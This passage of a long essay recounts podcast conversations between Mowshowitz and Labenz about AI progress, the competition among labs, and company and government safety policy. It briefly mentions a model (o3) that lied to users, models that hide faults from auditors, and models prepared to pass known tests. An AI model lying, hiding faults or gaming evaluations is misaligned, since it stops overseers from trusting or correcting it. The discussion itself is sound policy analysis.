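The assessment clearly affected Mowshowitz, whose tone was much more urgent than in September 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear.

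People's main remaining contribution is judgement about what to work on. In an experiment Anthropic describes, Claude agents designed and ran their own research on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. By Mowshowitz's test, this is still the middle game.

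### Growth and jobs

Cowen had said AI might add half a percentage point to annual economic growth, and that this would be amazing. In March 2026 Labenz asked how much it was adding already. Mowshowitz guessed half a point to a full point, and Labenz's gut feeling was about the same. Neither had tried to work it out carefully. Mowshowitz reasoned that tariffs and uncertainty should have made 2025 a bad year for American business, but it had been a good one. That is weak evidence, because anything else that helped business would have had the same effect.

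He was more confident about jobs. Sceptics said companies were blaming AI for layoffs when they had simply hired too many people during the pandemic. Mowshowitz agreed that the companies had overhired, but couldn't remember any of these sceptics predicting that productivity would rise while employment fell. He thought AI had mostly affected hiring so far. A company that needs two years to make a new worker productive may decide to wait for an AI that can do the job.

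Economists usually reply that displaced workers will find new kinds of work, as farm workers did. Mowshowitz answers that this time AI will do the new jobs too, and that people who can adapt over a generation can't necessarily adapt in a few months. His answer depends on AI becoming as general as he expects. If it stays poor at some broad class of work, the economists could still be right.

Both men disliked the talk of getting rich quickly to escape a "permanent underclass". Labenz called it "flagrant defection". Mowshowitz agreed, and didn't think the plan would work. He said a record of share ownership won't protect anyone if humans lose control, and he expects even the "underclass" in the United States to have what would now count as a million-dollar income if humans keep it.

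### The live players

Labenz said in March 2026 that Mowshowitz had almost always named the same three live players, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Labenz kept looking for others to add. In 2023 they also discussed Meta, China and start-ups such as Character AI and Inflection, and Mowshowitz said that Meta scared him more than all of China. In November 2024 they considered Safe Superintelligence, which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had started in order to build superintelligence without selling products first. Mowshowitz doubted that it would succeed, or that the result would be safe if it did. The company was still on the list in April 2025, along with Meta, xAI, and DeepSeek and other Chinese companies.

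By March 2026 both men had narrowed their list of companies that could build AGI to three. They considered Anthropic and OpenAI about even, with Anthropic perhaps slightly ahead. Mowshowitz saw a large and growing gap between third place and fourth.

He blamed Meta's fall on its failure to turn money into results. It had offered researchers enormous pay but had just postponed its next model again. He thought Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, mainly wanted AI to sell advertising and improve Instagram, and could do that more cheaply by licensing a model from one of the three leaders.

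Elon Musk's xAI can't give up so easily, because Musk believes that the most advanced AI will determine the future and that he has to build it himself. Mowshowitz called Grok 4.2 probably the most disappointing major release by any big AI company. He thought Musk's habit of overworking staff and his attacks on safety work drove away the people xAI needed. He also doubted that data centres in space would arrive in time, or that data from Tesla's cars and robots would make up for weaker general intelligence.

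Meta and xAI had plenty of computing power but were falling behind for lack of talent. In his account of the endgame, however, talent stops mattering if AI takes over the research, and computing power counts for more. A company with enough chips might then catch up if it is close enough to the front.

He thought the shortage of chips was decisive for the Chinese companies. Even if China solved the technical problems of making advanced chips, he expected it to need about five years to produce enough of them. He thought its engineers were talented but had specialised in following quickly and doing more with less, and would need time to learn how to lead. He treated DeepSeek's delayed V4 model as the company's last chance to prove him wrong.

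Labenz wondered how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. He had assumed the hard part was knowing what to do with the data. Mowshowitz replied that distillation provides better data, much as questioning an expert physicist can teach you more than reading a long textbook. This helps a company catch up more than it helps it take the lead.

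Mowshowitz's boldest claim was that Google could drop out of the race. In February 2024 he preferred Gemini to its rivals, but by November he and Labenz were discussing why it was third. By March 2026 he thought that Gemini did well on benchmarks but was unpleasant and "paranoid" to work with, that Google's coding agents weren't serious competitors, and that its teams fought one another. He worried most about the coding agents, because a company without good ones would improve its next model more slowly and fall further behind.

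Labenz disagreed. During his son's illness he had asked Gemini, Claude and GPT the same medical questions and found them broadly comparable. He also suggested that Google could simply borrow Anthropic's constitution. Mowshowitz thought Google could fix its problems but that its culture would stop it, though he would not rule Hassabis out. Labenz and Mowshowitz were partly judging different abilities, since a model can answer medical questions well and still be poor at building its successor.

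Mowshowitz said he wouldn't be surprised if Google had fallen out of the leading group by June or July, and in August he counted only two companies at the frontier. As of December 2026, the strongest public models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Google's models have therefore held up better than he thought they might.

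## What did they think companies and governments should do?

In July 2023, Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI's leader understood the danger of AI but that the company lacked a culture of safety. Much of what he and Labenz have said about AI companies concerns this gap.

### OpenAI's promises

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI that is smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had at the time, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. In the second May 2024 episode, Mowshowitz cited a report that the team had asked for only a fraction of the 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests.

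Mowshowitz thought the promise was modest to begin with. He expected OpenAI to have ten times as much computing power two years later, when 20% of the original amount would be only 2% of the total. Labenz couldn't see why the company would let people walk out over so little. Mowshowitz answered that computing power was only the last straw. He said Sutskever had lost his influence in the company, and each departure made the remaining safety staff trust it less.

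OpenAI also made departing employees promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Mowshowitz dislikes interfering with contracts, but he thought it might be reasonable for the law not to enforce this one, because the public needs to hear about safety problems at AI companies. OpenAI largely backed down. By November 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who had refused to sign, had his shares back and was free to criticise the company.

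Mowshowitz concluded that people should treat OpenAI as an ordinary fast-growing start-up until it proved otherwise. He didn't think there was an emergency, because Leike would have said if there were. That is a reasonable inference about Leike, who had just criticised the company in public, but the agreements made the silence of other former employees much less reassuring.

In the November 2024 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's plan to become a more normal for-profit company "the biggest theft I've ever seen". The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI seemed likely to end up with about 25% of the company, and he thought 49% was the lowest share anyone could defend. Labenz was more sympathetic to OpenAI. He argued that nobody had known at the start that the work would cost tens of billions of dollars, and that without new investors the nonprofit's share might be worth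 nothing. In October 2025 the nonprofit ended up with about 26%, but it kept the power to appoint the company's directors, which Mowshowitz had expected it to lose.

### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards the company would need before it went ahead with more dangerous models. Labenz had understood the policy as a promise to stop if Anthropic could no longer proceed safely. In early 2026 Anthropic revised it, saying that the company couldn't drop out of the AI race alone and that the world would be worse off if it did.

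In the March 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for saying this openly, but he thought it had broken a promise. The policy had always allowed for changes, yet staff had talked about it as a serious commitment. People had taken this into account when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it, as had Mowshowitz when advising them. He didn't think events excused the change, because the world had developed much as Anthropic expected. This was the second such disappointment, since many people had earlier come to believe that Anthropic would never push the frontier forward, though nobody has found an unqualified public promise.

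He had already seen the old policy weaken in practice. Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were dangerous, so it relied on its staff's judgement that they were fine. Mowshowitz agreed with both releases. What worried him was how Anthropic would decide a close case without good tests. He concluded that its real policy was to ask people to trust its judgement, and that they should look at its record before doing so. (He hadn't yet read the new policy in detail, so this was a verdict on the broken promise and not on the new rules.)

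Labenz asked Mowshowitz whether he would have preferred Anthropic to stop, and Mowshowitz said no. For a long time he had thought the company did more harm than good by intensifying the race, but its alignment research and its willingness to stand by its principles had changed his mind.

The latest example was Anthropic's conflict with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The department wanted the right to use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic refused to allow its use in weapons that kill without a human decision or for mass surveillance of Americans. Labenz objected to these weapons more strongly than Mowshowitz did. Mowshowitz thought there was little real dispute about them, since Anthropic and the department both accepted that language models weren't ready.

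The surveillance dispute was real, because American agencies can legally gather or buy huge amounts of data about people. They have never had enough staff to analyse it all, but AI removes that limit. Mowshowitz thought such surveillance is mostly legal but shouldn't be, so a promise to obey the law offers little protection. In his view the department may do whatever the law allows, and a company may decline to help. The department could have cancelled the contract, but it instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two ended up in court.

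Labenz had some sympathy for the government because AI companies may soon rival it in power. The best argument for the department's terms is that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how to defend the country. That is a good reason to find another supplier, but not to punish the one that refused its terms.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has publicly shamed Anthropic in the hope that some of its staff will quit. She had also accused Mowshowitz of not being angry at Anthropic over domestic surveillance, although Anthropic was refusing to do it. Mowshowitz thought she was driving away far more people than she persuaded. Labenz agreed, but he valued her as a "little voice on my shoulder". He thought many people at Anthropic would have reacted much as she does if they could have seen today's company five years earlier. Mowshowitz also wanted to keep hearing from her. He had recommended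 her organisation to donors two years in a row, and he included her criticisms of him in his posts.

### SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The final version required developers to publish a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths, keep the ability to shut down the models they controlled, and hire outside auditors every year. It also protected whistleblowers and let the state's attorney general sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

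In the May 2024 episode, Mowshowitz said the bill's core requirement was that a company say what it is doing and answer for it if it lied. He had mostly looked for places where the draft went too far. He thought one clause was plainly a mistake because it could have let a developer who modified another company's model pass all the blame to the original developer. That would be unfair to the original developer and would let the one who modified the model ignore the safety rules.

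Some people wanted tougher criminal penalties, but Mowshowitz would have left them alone because the draft's only criminal penalties, for perjury, had already caused a panic. He was more interested in banning agreements like OpenAI's. He also thought outside testing was essential unless people deeply trusted a company, because a company that knows the tests can prepare a model to pass them.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has also been a guest on the show, was one of the bill's best-known opponents. He argued that governments should regulate what people do with AI instead of the models themselves. A model is a general tool, so its developer can't foresee every use. Holding the developer responsible for other people's misuse would discourage companies from publishing models that anyone can modify. This argument is strong when applied to misuse, but much weaker against the danger that worries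 Mowshowitz most, a model that does harm nobody asked for. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether people were using them in risky settings.

In November 2024 Mowshowitz called the veto "a giant disaster". Both he and Labenz had supported the final bill, though Labenz had wavered when an earlier draft seemed to give a new oversight body too much power. Mowshowitz expected other states to fill the gap with rules for each use of AI, like those in a bill then under discussion in Texas. He thought such rules would be very expensive and do nothing about the risk of extinction. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that they would cripple the industry or leave only the biggest companies able to comply.

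So far the outcome has been better than that. Texas passed a much narrower law in 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It leaves out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and duty of reasonable care, but it keeps most of what Mowshowitz had called the heart of the bill. Ball had proposed transparency rules with Kokotajlo by late 2024, so the two sides had been closer on disclosure than on liability.

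### Chips and data centres

In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell China the H20, a weakened AI chip, in return for 15% of the revenue. In the September 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz called this a mistake and said selling the much stronger B30A would be far worse.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wanted as much of the world as possible to run on American chips. Mowshowitz replied that China wants far more chips than it can get from every source combined, so its own chipmakers will sell everything they can make, whatever Nvidia does, and each Nvidia chip adds to China's total without replacing a Chinese one. He wasn't worried by forecasts that China would triple its production, because it was starting from a very small number.

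But China was turning down the H20 chips, which baffled Labenz. Mowshowitz thought its leaders didn't believe in AGI and cared more about making their own chips. He said they might also fear hidden spying devices, or be bargaining. He thought both countries were making a mistake, the US by offering the chips and China by refusing them.

Labenz said in his introduction that he either disagreed about the H20 or was extremely uncertain, but hadn't argued the point because the conversation was already so long. His remarks in other episodes suggest a reason for his doubts. He seems to worry more about turning China into an enemy than about how many chips it has. In November 2024 he described an American plan to hold China back by cutting off its chips, gain a decisive military lead, and then invite other countries to join on American terms, and said it "sounds crazy to me." By August 2026 he had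 visited China and wanted friendlier relations and joint research.

Mowshowitz shares some of that worry. He had told Labenz that if the United States loudly seeks permanent superiority, its rivals have every reason to stop it, and that the United States has to talk to China. But he didn't think that letting China catch up and hoping for the best was a plan. His argument about supply is convincing on computing power, but it is still unclear how much harder the export controls make it to reach the international agreement he also wants. In December 2025 Trump went further and approved sales of the H200, a stronger chip than the H20.

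In March 2026 Labenz asked whether people worried about AI should support Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to halt data centre construction as a way to buy time. Mowshowitz praised Sanders for taking the risk of extinction seriously but opposed the halt. He argued that TSMC in Taiwan, the world's leading chipmaker, is already making as many chips as it can, and that they will all go into data centres somewhere, at best in Canada and at worst in a less friendly country with poor security. This argument is persuasive if other countries can supply the land and electricity just as quickly, but otherwise a halt would buy some time.

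### Slowing down

In the summer of 2026 many employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in favour of slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, signed it, though he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate". In the August 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz asked what the companies could agree to.

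He suggested simple rules about training, such as a limit on the share of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz opposed writing such rules into law. He compared them to the European rule that made Apple adopt the USB-C plug, which is sensible now but could be hard to undo if a better plug comes along. He also expected companies to invent ways around a ban, and thought the new methods would be worse because nobody would have had years to learn their faults.

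He preferred strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if nobody can show that it was careless. The developer would be liable when an AI did something that would be a crime if a person did it on purpose, unless somebody had tricked the AI. He was thinking of harm to outsiders. Users accept some risk of a wiped hard drive because they get the benefits, but Hugging Face never agreed to let OpenAI's model attack it. Liability should work well for damage that a company can pay for, but it does much less to prevent a catastrophe, because there may be nobody left to sue and a company can't lose more than it has.

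Mowshowitz thought the easiest first step was an antitrust waiver. Trump would announce that AI companies were free to test one another's models and make agreements about safety. Labenz asked why the companies didn't just go ahead and fight any challenge in court. Mowshowitz said that company lawyers are cautious, and that judges have good reason to be suspicious when rivals make agreements. But he guessed that if OpenAI and Anthropic announced a sensible deal, the White House would now claim it as a victory.

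Even with the president's approval, customers or other private parties could sue the companies under antitrust law, because a presidential announcement can't block private suits. Only Congress could protect the companies from these suits.

Labenz also worried that outside auditors go easy on AI companies to be invited back. Mowshowitz was less concerned. He said an undeserved bond rating can go unnoticed for years, but users would have discovered within two days that o3 lied, whatever an auditor had written. However, users can't catch faults that a model hides, or faults in a model that the company uses only internally.

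### Would a three-month delay cost much?

Mowshowitz thought that anyone in 2020 would have agreed to only ever use AI three months behind the best if that made a catastrophe much less likely, because they would get the same future three months later. He thought the delay would be a tragedy only if AI was improving so fast that every step mattered enormously, and in that case people should be frightened of the speed.

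If the benefits of AI multiply by *g* each year, someone three months behind has *g*^(−1/4) of the benefits they would otherwise have at any moment. They lose 16% if the benefits double every year, and 44% if the benefits grow tenfold, a rate Mowshowitz mentioned in the same conversation. So, as he said, the delay does little harm when progress is slow and much more when it is fast. Even when progress is fast, most people would only have to wait, though some would die before a new treatment reached them.

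Mowshowitz himself gave a reason to doubt the experiment's assumption that the delay makes catastrophe much less likely. If companies only delay their releases, they can keep using their newest models internally to build the next ones. Their lead over everyone else then grows, and people outside the companies see less of what is coming.

He therefore wanted to limit how much computing power companies can use to train the next frontier model, and to lower that limit the more AI speeds up research. He also floated a cap on the computing power a company can spend on running unreleased models. A company would then have to release each model before using it heavily to build the next, which would give the world time to react. But the cap would also reward companies for releasing models early, including models that need more testing.

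Labenz asked how an agreement could define recursive self-improvement, since he could only say that he would know it when he saw it. Mowshowitz didn't think anyone could define it by listing forbidden techniques, so he kept returning to blunt measures such as the number of chips.

He wasn't yet calling for a global pause, but he would actively support slowing the leading companies if AI was about to take over AI research on a large scale, or if people could use it for biological or cyber attacks that better defences couldn't stop in time. He wanted all the major companies, and ideally other countries, to join the slowdown. He put the chance of a serious biological incident in the next twelve months at roughly 5%. The condition about AI research now looks close to being met, since by November he was writing that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away.

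The US government has gained more control over releases than over training. An executive order in June 2026 set up a "voluntary" system that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Mowshowitz said nobody seriously pretended the system was voluntary, because Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable and then had to do so anyway. Such a system can keep a dangerous model from the public, but it doesn't stop a company from using that model to build the next one.
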